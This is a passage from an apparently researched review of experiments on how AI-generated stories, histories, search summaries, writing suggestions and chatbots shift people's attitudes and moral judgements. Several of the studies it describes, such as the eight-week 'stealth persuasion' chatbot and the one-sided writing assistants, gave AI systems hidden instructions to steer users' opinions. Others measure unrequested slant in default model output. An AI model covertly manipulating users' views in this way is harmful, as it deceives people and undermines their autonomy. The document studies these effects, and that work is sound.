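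The second experiment, with 489 Americans, produced the same effect for stories set in the present. The effect was smaller for science fiction (d = 0.17) and could be due to chance. Messingschlager and Appel suggest that readers consider a machine better qualified to write science fiction than stories set in the present. People who liked AI reacted to the label about as strongly as people who did not.

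Both experiments took place before ChatGPT existed. The introduction to the AI was also longer than the line about Baker, which may have distracted some readers. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 71 of the 423 recruits because they could not correctly name the supposed author a few minutes later. The d of 0.45 therefore applies to people who noticed and remembered the label. A small notice on a book's sales page would probably have a smaller effect.

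Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans measured the penalty on a much larger scale, in 16 experiments with 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. They reversed Messingschlager and Appel's approach by using only text written by ChatGPT, which some readers believed a person had written. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that disclosing that AI wrote the text lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. Berg calls the penalty "sticky" because neither giving the AI human qualities nor presenting the work as a collaboration reliably reduced it.

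The researchers' *Online Appendix* shows more variation between the experiments. In one with 2,755 readers of poems and prose, disclosure clearly lowered enjoyment but not ratings of creativity or quality. Another, with 2,739 readers, used similar stories about humans, animals or aliens. The penalty for enjoyment and creativity was smaller when the characters were aliens, which fits the science-fiction result. Using animals made no difference. In a third experiment, readers who knew about the AI thought the writing was less authentic, less meaningful and had taken less effort. These impressions seemed to explain most of the penalty.

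The table puts the main results on a common, if rough, scale.

| Experiments | What differed between the groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | The text | AI stories 5% less absorbing |
| Sears and Weisberg | The text | AI stories 8% more engaging |
| Sears and Weisberg | The stated author | AI stories rated 3% higher if believed human |
| Messingschlager and Appel, first experiment | The stated author | Human stories 11% less absorbing if believed AI |
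| University of Michigan release, 16 experiments | The stated author | AI writing rated 6% lower if disclosed |

AI-written text does better than human-written text in some studies and worse in others, but labelling a text as AI-written has lowered its ratings in all of them. The label's effect is modest. A 5% gap in Appel and colleagues' study corresponded to a d of 0.21, so the Michigan penalty is probably a d of 0.2 to 0.3 if the ratings were similarly spread out. The effect may also be shrinking as people get used to AI writing, but nobody has repeated the same experiment over several years to check.

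People may still be willing to read a story that they rate lower because AI wrote it. In *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* (2025), The Conversation describes a study in which everyone read the same AI-written story, but some believed that it was by the author Jason Brown. Those who knew that AI had written it judged it more harshly, but they were willing to spend as much time and money on it as the others were.

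### When the book has no label

Chakrabarty and colleagues found no disclosure of AI use in any of the AI-written novels they identified on Amazon. Buyers of those books are in much the same position as participants who read an AI story under a person's name. A pen name on the cover works as a false human label, since Messingschlager and Appel created their supposed author, Mika J. Baker, with only a name and one line of biography. In Sears and Weisberg's study, AI text credited to a human author got the highest ratings. Experiments with stories labelled as AI-written will therefore tend to underestimate how much commercial AI fiction absorbs its readers.

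It is less clear how much persuasion a label would prevent. As an illustration, assume that a fall of one standard deviation in absorption lowers agreement with a story by 0.2 standard deviations. A label that reduces absorption by 0.45 standard deviations would then reduce agreement by 0.09, about a quarter of the average effect of a human-written story. The true reduction could be larger, because labels also make readers argue against the story. But people who read the book anyway would probably still take in most of what they would have without the label.

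Readers are bad at identifying AI-written fiction without labels. In Sears and Weisberg's follow-up tests with about 900 people, participants identified the author correctly 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other, when chance would be 50%. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but people who said they knew a lot about literature did not. In Appel and colleagues' study, readers who suspected that AI had written a story were less absorbed in it, whether or not they were right. They gave their guess after reading, so some may have suspected AI because the story bored them. But if suspicion does make stories less absorbing, it affects human fiction nearly as often as AI fiction when readers cannot tell the two apart.

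By contrast, people who ask a chatbot for a story know that an AI wrote it. The label experiments suggest that this knowledge should weaken the story's effect on them. However, participants in those experiments had not asked for an AI story, whereas the heaviest users in Gupta and colleagues' chat logs asked for dozens. These users may not mind a machine author, or they may care more about getting the plot they wanted.

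### An experiment on values

These studies mainly measure quality, enjoyment and absorption. The outcome closest to a value is story-consistent beliefs, which Chu and Liu measured. Testing whether AI fiction changes values would take a different experiment, which the existing results can help design.

The stories should be ones that a model writes when given a short prompt, because that is probably what many people get. Rettberg and Wigers found that gpt-4o-mini's plots favour tradition and security over self-direction, so the researchers could predict in advance that readers would shift in that direction. They would assign people at random to four groups:

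- AI-written stories with no label
- the same AI-written stories with a clear AI label
- stories that human authors wrote from the same prompts, with no label
- articles on a neutral subject, such as gardening

Comparing the first and last groups would show whether unlabelled AI fiction changes values. Comparing the first and third would show whether it matters that AI wrote the stories, and comparing the first two would show the effect of a label. Each group's stories should come from a large pool, as in Appel and colleagues' study, so that the result doesn't depend on any single story. Each participant should also read more than one. Most of the stories in these experiments take about two minutes to read, and reading ten longer ones over a fortnight would be closer to how people read fiction.

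Researchers would measure the main outcome by having participants fill in Schwartz's portrait questionnaire a week before the first story and again four weeks after the last. They should also ask what participants think about the stories' subjects, such as whether young people should move back to their hometowns, and what participants think other people value. These answers would help distinguish a change in values from a change in attitudes or perceived norms.

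To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ between two groups, the number of people needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{15.7 \times (1 - r^2)}{d^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between a person's scores before and after, and 15.7 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 80% chance. For a d of 0.1, a study that only measured values afterwards would need about 1,570 people per group. Asking everyone beforehand removes much of the variation between individuals. With an $r$ of 0.7, within the range that Schwartz's questionnaire has achieved over a few weeks, about 800 per group would be enough. Four groups would then need 3,200 people who finish, or roughly 4,300 recruits if a quarter drop out.

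A study of that size is well within reach of researchers who have already run experiments with 27,000 people, although paying participants for several hours of reading would cost far more than paying them for two minutes. Comparing AI and human authors is harder. If human stories moved readers by 0.1 and AI stories by 0.15, detecting the difference of 0.05 would take about 3,200 people in each group. The smaller study could show that AI fiction changes values but be too small to show whether it changes them more than human fiction does.

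## Experiments with AI-written history, search summaries and writing suggestions

People who look up a strike or a food additive want information, so they may not notice when a text also favours one side. Reference material could therefore influence readers without absorbing them in a story or putting them on guard by arguing openly. Researchers have tested this by giving adults a short history, a page of search results or a writing assistant, and asking for their opinions a few minutes later. These experiments are the closest evidence there is on AI-written lessons and news, although they did not study pupils using an AI textbook.

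### Four versions of the same history

Shu and colleagues tested latent and prompted bias in one experiment. Their 1,912 participants, who broadly matched the American population in age, income and politics, read about the Seattle General Strike and a series of student protests in 1968 that led many universities to create ethnic studies departments.

Each person read both histories in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default AI version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher and asked for a summary. For the other two, they first gave it a set of liberal or conservative answers to survey questions, so that it wrote as if it held those opinions. The AI versions kept to the facts but framed them differently. Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether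 curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | 0.28 |

The gap between the default version and Wikipedia is small. If one reader of each is picked at random, there is a 54% chance that the reader of the default version is the more liberal one. By this measure, Wikipedia is about one-third of the way from the conservative version to the liberal one, and the default version is about two-thirds.

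The default result matters most here because it is the only one with a slant nobody asked for, but it is also the least certain. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default version had no significant effect on any of them. The liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative version significantly moved only conservatives, by 0.17 points.

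Small groups are part of the explanation. Each version had about 480 readers, or about 160 from each political group if the groups were equally large. A comparison of that size would detect a true d of 0.14 only about a quarter of the time. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for no effect, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. If the text had no effect in any group, it could not have changed the overall average. The overall difference may instead come from readers' politics, which the comparison does not seem to adjust for. If the default version happened to get a few more liberal readers than Wikipedia did, its average would be higher whatever the text said. The 54% figure therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

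Another problem is that both events were left-wing movements. A model that describes every protest movement sympathetically would look liberal in this experiment, but might look conservative if it wrote about a tax revolt. Shu and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-4o write about similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. Its default accounts still tended toward a liberal framing, even with simpler instructions, which suggests that the slant is fairly general in GPT-4o. However, no participants read those extra accounts, so the evidence for an effect on readers still comes from only two events.

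Research cited in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* found Wikipedia broadly neutral, but less so in political articles. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether the default version moved readers to the left, Wikipedia moved them to the right, or both moved them the same way by different amounts. Wikipedia is still a sensible comparison for judging how AI might change a society, because many people would otherwise have read it.

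### What readers remembered

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, also tested how much people learned. In the first experiment, 193 people read a 500-word account of the Seattle strike, written either by ChatGPT or by a labour history project at the University of Washington. The second appears to be the history experiment described above, since it had the same events, versions and number of people. In both, people who read the AI account answered more factual questions correctly than people who read the human one (d = 0.48).

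The first comparison favoured the AI because the researchers had given ChatGPT the quiz questions and answers and told it to cover them. In the second, they chose questions that readers could answer from any version, and the AI's advantage was just as large. Karell and colleagues suspect the AI accounts were easier to read, since their sentences tended to be shorter.

Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also remembered more than readers of Wikipedia, and the conservative version's readers did slightly better than the other AI groups. Good scores on a memory test would therefore not show a teacher whether an AI-written lesson was slanted. It is somewhat reassuring that the default AI history improved readers' memory of the facts more than three times as much as it shifted their opinions, measured in standard deviations.

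### Summaries of search results and discussions

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Participants given the same topic saw the same 12 results, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some saw only these results. Others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

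The table shows how far the summaries moved people toward their own side, compared with the page that had no summary.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits (d) | Summary of harms (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Views on restricting it by law | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

The summaries contained only information already on the page, so new information cannot explain the difference. They worked by presenting only some of the results and making them easy to absorb. An AI news summary could have the same effect by repeating only part of a balanced article.

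Half of the summaries were at the top of the page, where search engines usually put them, and half were in the middle. Those at the top had a larger effect on attitudes. Combining the published figures gives a d of roughly 0.33 at the top and 0.19 in the middle. Placement made no significant difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI. But Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust after showing the page, so the page may have affected those answers.

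Unlike people doing real searches, the participants had not chosen the question and could not click on any of the results. Real summaries are also less likely to give only one side. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, 6% of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets got a left-leaning summary, and 9% of those from right-leaning outlets got a right-leaning one. The risk was higher for some subjects, such as gender and diversity, where 14% of neutral articles got a left-leaning summary and 3% a right-leaning one. Those browsers summarised single articles, which probably leaves less room for selection than summarising a page of conflicting results.

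AI summaries of what other people think may also affect perceived norms. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read imitation discussion threads on political topics. When an AI summary gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, people moved further toward the majority view than after reading the comments alone. When the summary described the discussion in words, polarised threads seemed more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

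With only 144 participants, these results are provisional. But they suggest that a summary can influence readers just by making one opinion look popular or two opinions look equally common. Summaries may also change the discussion. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found in two larger simulations of social media that people wrote better comments when they had an AI summary, but took part less.

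Rewriting can also make readers more open to news from the other side. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), conservatives responded better to headlines after a language model had removed their partisan slant, and liberals did not respond worse. The edits worked less well than the models predicted. The study used few headlines, all from April 2025, and some edits may have changed the meaning as well as the slant. The effect might also disappear if readers clicked through to an article that still had its original slant.

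### Suggestions while people write

Writing assistants influence people while they are putting their own opinions into words. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, with hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media.

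In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, so laziness does not explain the result very well. Only about 14% guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so a wish to please the researchers does not explain it very well either.

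Much of the same team then ran two larger experiments, with 2,582 people in total, and again found that writers' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) describes how the experiments worked.

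In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and some had an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. On a five-point scale, the people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

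The second experiment involved 1,097 people whose opinions the researchers had measured weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from GPT-4. People who got suggestions moved from their earlier opinions toward the position those suggestions supported, while those who wrote alone did not. This is stronger evidence than a single survey after the task because it compares people's answers with their own earlier ones. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

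The cause of the shift is less clear. The comparison with the list suggests that writing with an assistant changes people's views more than reading its arguments does. But people with the list saw the arguments once, before they started writing, while people with the assistant saw suggestions repeatedly, each fitted to the sentence they were writing, until shortly before the survey. Repetition or timing could account for some of the difference.

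The roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions in the first experiment also ended up closer to the assistant's view. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that merely seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift people's views. However, these people chose not to accept any, so they may have differed from the average person in the group that wrote alone. For instance, some may have already favoured testing and had plenty of their own arguments.

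All of these assistants had instructions to take a side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested what happens when nobody asks for a slant. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek wrote another version based on the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI's version until it matched their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

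Readers who did not know which version was which thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confidence (by 7.8 points). In a later test, AI writing that distorted the writer more also persuaded readers more. Röttger and colleagues did not report whether the writers' own opinions changed, but their results show how a latent bias can reach readers under a real person's name, with that person's approval. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that AI editing of social media posts changed the direction of users' messages on contested topics.

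### Why writing may move people more than reading

Someone writing with an AI assistant has to follow the arguments it suggests, as a reader would, but also decide whether to use them, fit them into a paragraph and perhaps find examples to support them. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a one-sided assistant, and replayed each session on screen to help them remember what they had been thinking.

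Bhat and colleagues describe a three-step process. First, a suggestion interrupts the writer's own train of thought. One participant said that because there was a sentence to read, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing". Second, the writer decides whether to accept the suggestion, usually by asking whether it seems true, which is an easy test to pass. A participant who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Third, the writer rewords the suggestion or adds a personal experience. By then the argument sounds like the writer's own, and it does not feel like outside influence because the writer could have deleted it at any time.

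The logs from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment fit this account. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 of the sessions and sorted the text into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion about a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that a person wrote about it. When they counted only the words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high as without a suggestion.

These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the writer had already typed. A person who brought up addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the writers' own interests cannot explain why people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

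Writing about different topics does not by itself change an opinion. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons why it might:

- Cognitive dissonance. People feel uncomfortable when they have written something they do not believe, so they adjust their opinion to match.
- Self-perception. People with no firm opinion work out what they think from what they have just written.
- Biased scanning. The arguments they wrote about come to mind more easily when the survey asks for their opinion.

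The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. If biased scanning is the main cause, the shift should fade as people forget the arguments. If people have instead concluded that they are the sort of person who opposes the death penalty, the shift could last longer and affect their views on other issues.

New information seems to be a smaller part of the explanation. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, people's posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, and leaned about as strongly to the end. If the assistant's arguments had gradually convinced people, their posts should have moved further toward its side as they went on.

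An experiment on hiring shows that suggested wording can affect decisions as well as stated opinions. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes how people wrote about a job candidate called either John or Jennifer and then proposed a salary. They usually offered Jennifer less. When an AI assistant suggested words about confidence and analytical skill, qualities more often associated with men, the gap largely disappeared. The researchers attribute this to the words the evaluators used, since the assistant did not argue for equal pay. The evaluators judged Jennifer differently but may not have changed their views about women in general.

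### Whether warnings help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people that the text might be biased before they wrote, and told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in people's attitudes.

Röttger and colleagues had no more success when they showed 669 new writers a pop-up and required them to acknowledge it. Some of the writers were told that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme, which most writers had said they would not want. The pop-up did not make writers edit the AI's text more often or like it less. Asking the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help either. Generating several drafts and having a separate model choose among them did reduce the unwanted changes, but people were less willing to use the result.

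Telling readers that AI wrote a factual text has similarly modest effects. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label on a news article about universal basic income made readers think the article was less accurate, but had little other effect. In Karell and colleagues' study, labels also made no significant difference to how much participants remembered.

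In one recent experiment, warnings did make people harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Without a warning, their agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. A general notice that AI models have biases and that developers try to correct them reduced persuasion less than the partisan warnings did.

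The difference may come from what people were warned about and how they could respond. People have a reason to argue with a chatbot that is biased against their own party, and those who received the strongest warning did argue more. A writing assistant gives users no one to argue with, because its suggestions appear as the next part of their own sentences. Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings may need to appear beside each biased suggestion, but these experiments didn't test that.

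Successful warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was giving the economists' view, so the warning mostly helped people keep their misconceptions. A notice on every AI-written history could likewise make readers resist accurate accounts as well as slanted ones.

### From a paid session to a schoolbook

Most of these effects come from slants that the researchers put there.

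| Material | Source of the slant | Effect on attitudes (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Default AI history, compared with Wikipedia | The model itself | 0.14 |
| Liberal or conservative AI history, compared with Wikipedia | The researchers' prompt | 0.28 or 0.13 |
| One-sided search summary, compared with none | The researchers' prompt | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| One-sided GPT-3 writing assistant, compared with none | The researchers' prompt | 0.19 to 0.22 |

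The last three rows are evidence of what a company or government could do if it wanted to influence people. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately used a strong slant for this reason. Only the first row is about what a reader gets from an ordinary request to a model, and that model is from 2024.

The researchers also chose subjects on which people could plausibly change their minds. Jakesch and colleagues picked social media partly because few people have entrenched views on it, and Karell and colleagues picked the Seattle strike because most Americans know little about it. Effects on religion or abortion might be smaller. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues included the death penalty, on which many people have firm opinions.

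Payment could affect the results in either direction. Xu and colleagues paid participants $1 for a session that typically took under five minutes, which gave them a reason to read a page they would otherwise ignore, but not to think hard about it. Someone making a real decision about raw milk might read more carefully or look for a second source.

All participants answered soon after reading or writing, while the arguments were still fresh. By contrast, the effects of China's politics textbooks lasted for years after the course.

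These experiments also measured attitudes to particular issues rather than values. Someone who came to view standardised testing more favourably may only have remembered a good argument for fair admissions.

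## Experiments that follow people for weeks or change their real feeds

A one-sided summary that shifts readers' views by a quarter of a standard deviation will hardly change a society if the effect fades within days, but it could matter a lot if part of the effect lasts and the next summary adds to it. To find out which happens, researchers have to question the same people again weeks later or change what they see every day. The experiments that do this mostly involve chatbots and social media feeds. None gave people AI-written books or news for weeks, so they are only indirect evidence about AI-generated culture.

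### Decay, dropout and repeated exposure

Shifts in opinion usually shrink once the material that caused them stops, which researchers call decay. The Fox viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN, for example, had nearly returned to their old views after two months. Repeated exposure works against decay. Suppose that each week's reading moves a person by an amount $a$, and that a share $r$ of any shift survives to the next week. After $n$ weeks, the total shift is

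$$a\left(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}\right) = a \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

If 80% of a shift survives from one week to the next, the total levels off at five times the effect of a single week. If only half survives, the total levels off at twice the effect of a single week. This formula tends to overstate the total because it assumes that the tenth text works as well as the first. An argument may have little further effect on someone who has already read it nine times.

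Long studies also lose participants, which causes bias if people leave because of the treatment. Suppose a slanted chatbot annoys the people who disagree with it, and a third of them quit the study. Those who remain will, on average, agree with the chatbot more than the comparison group does, even if it persuaded nobody. Researchers therefore check whether similar numbers and kinds of people left each group.

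### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested repeated exposure in conditions close to ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week on whatever they liked.

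For 1,422 of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot. During the final survey, about 510 people from the ordinary-chatbot group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

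The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion, which could easily be chance, and by 21 points after the open conversation. Dropout is unlikely to explain the difference, since 81% of each group answered the final survey.

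The gap is easier to explain if we split persuasion into two steps, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) do in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. People have to receive a message and then accept it.

In the eight-week study, the first step often failed. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had never seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home page, but 40% still went without. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points, so the average effect on those it reached was about

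$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so the second step was weak too. When a conversation included passages on basic income, they typically totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

There was also no sign that the effects accumulated. Weekly surveys did not show them growing over the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third saw 2.4 times as many persuasive passages as the bottom third, but their opinions did not shift any more than the bottom third's.

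Part of the reason may be that the effect fades quickly. It was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous week. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The comparison between 1 and 21 points also favours the open conversation, because people answered immediately after it but might have seen their last hidden mention weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks later to measure how much of each effect remained, but cancelled it because the hidden mentions had such a small effect in the first survey. Nobody knows, therefore, how much of the 21-point effect would have lasted.

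In an earlier test on the same platform, researchers paid people to discuss social media's effect on mental health with a chatbot. For about a week in July 2026, the chatbot either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave both sides. The slant was hidden, but the topic was certain to come up.

| How people met the slant | When they answered | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
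| Brief hidden mentions over eight weeks | At the end | 0.03 |
| Hidden slant in a discussion of the topic | During that week | 0.17 |
| Hidden slant in a discussion of the topic | Three weeks later | 0.10 |
| Hidden slant in a discussion of the topic | About nine weeks after it ended | 0.03 (not significant) |
| One open attempt at persuasion | Straight afterwards | 0.36 |

The effect of the slanted discussion shrank by a little under a fifth each week. Its effect on a factual belief lasted best. People who had talked to the slanted chatbot were less likely to think that scientists consider social media harmful, and about half of that difference remained eight weeks later. Even at first, the discussion had barely changed their view of whether social media does more good than harm.

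### Whether slanted books and news resemble the mention or the conversation

A slanted clause in a news summary about something else is much like the chatbot's passing mentions, and probably has about as little effect. A text entirely about the subject is more like the social media test, because the reader is already thinking about the topic and does not know about the slant. The effect in that test, 0.17, is close to the 0.14 difference between readers of the default AI history and readers of Wikipedia. An opinion piece that openly argues for basic income is more like the open conversation, though people can stop reading it after a paragraph.

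Novels and textbooks fit neither pattern well. Someone can spend ten hours reading a novel, far longer than any of these conversations lasted, but novels rarely set out arguments. A school can make sure every pupil receives a textbook's message, which was the step that most often failed in the eight-week study.

The eight-week result may be weak evidence about a slant toward a broad value. Basic income is a single issue, so the chatbot could show its slant only when a relevant topic came up. But if a model's stories regularly put tradition ahead of self-direction, as Rettberg and Wigers found for gpt-4o-mini, readers meet that preference in nearly every story. Velez and colleagues point out, though, that a broader slant would be easier for outside auditors to detect because it would show up across many topics.

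A bigger difference is that a chatbot can respond to the person it is talking to. If someone objects that basic income would make people lazy, it can address that objection and then ask what they think of the reply. A writer has to guess readers' objections in advance and can't tell when they have stopped paying attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of seven studies whose results varied widely, and lists as one of the main reasons that some studies had the AI hold a conversation while others had it write a single message. Results from chatbots are therefore at most a rough guide to the effects of reading, and they probably overstate what a text of the same length would do.

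Few people seek out persuasion of either kind. Velez and colleagues cite company figures showing that in one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. On the researchers' own platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. The people who raise politics are likely to be the most engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

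Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that turning the ability to persuade into real influence may be hard. Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, although the best models now beat champion debaters in them. This is good evidence against dramatic effects but not against small ones, because nobody would notice a shift of one percentage point without a comparison group.

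### Whether chatbots change moral values

Two experiments tested moral judgement instead of political opinion, and both found effects that lasted two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles, for judging acts by moral rules such as never deliberately harming an innocent person. They gave another version utilitarian principles, for judging acts by their consequences for everyone's well-being.

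In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

Each dilemma described a harmful act. In half of them the act would do more good than harm, so the two principles conflict. In the other half it would do little good, so both principles reject it. If a person rejects a share $p_a$ of the acts when the principles agree and $p_c$ when they conflict, the standard method gives two scores:

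$$U = p_a - p_c \qquad\qquad D = \frac{p_c}{1 - U}$$

$U$ measures how much the person judges acts by their consequences, and $D$ measures how much the person rejects harm regardless of the consequences. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts when the principles agree, and five of the ten when they conflict, has a $U$ of 0.4 and a $D$ of 0.83.

Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored higher on $D$ than people who had talked to the utilitarian one (d = 0.90), who scored higher on $U$ (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 on $D$ and 0.73 on $U$.

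These scores are closer to a value than an opinion about one policy is, because they combine judgements on many subjects. But the participants had discussed the same 20 dilemmas that later produced their scores, so some may have just remembered their earlier conclusions. To show that a general principle had changed, the researchers would have needed new dilemmas at the follow-up. Lyu and colleagues also left out about a fifth of the 160 recruits, who had missed at least one session.

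In their second study, 274 Americans also gave their views on 11 proposed policies, ranging from abortion rights to compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. The rule-based chatbot raised people's $D$ scores, and people with higher $D$ scores were less willing to vote for any of the new policies. This suggests that the effect can spread to subjects the chatbot never mentioned. However, random assignment supports only the claim that the chatbot raised $D$ scores. People with high $D$ scores may oppose new policies for other reasons, such as a general dislike of change. Participants answered in the same session, so the study cannot show whether any effect on policy views lasted. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable indirect effect on any of the 11 policies.

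Teng and colleagues tested 53 young adults in Hong Kong, of whom 47 came back after about two weeks. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects.

The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the midpoint, and for strictness if the rating was below it. Ratings that started above the midpoint fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that started below it rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, though the follow-up included only 26 people in this group.

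Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the evidence is weak. Neither later change was statistically significant. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations also drifted down by 0.20 points over the whole period. Subtracting that drift leaves a shift toward leniency of 0.47 points on both occasions.

Another problem with the design is that the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance, so people tend to give more moderate ones when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because ratings of those acts averaged about 5.5 to begin with. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule this explanation out, but randomly assigning which way the chatbot argues would be more convincing.

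The paper's title refers to "moral values", but the study measured how people rated particular acts. The same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on what the chatbot argued, which is hard to describe as a change in one underlying value. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer was also small, and overall it had disappeared after two weeks.

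### Deep canvassing by AI

A larger trial found a much smaller effect that lasted longer. In deep canvassing, a campaigner has a long, personal conversation with a voter and encourages them to see things from someone else's point of view. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had a language model do this in *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk to it about immigration or smartphones.

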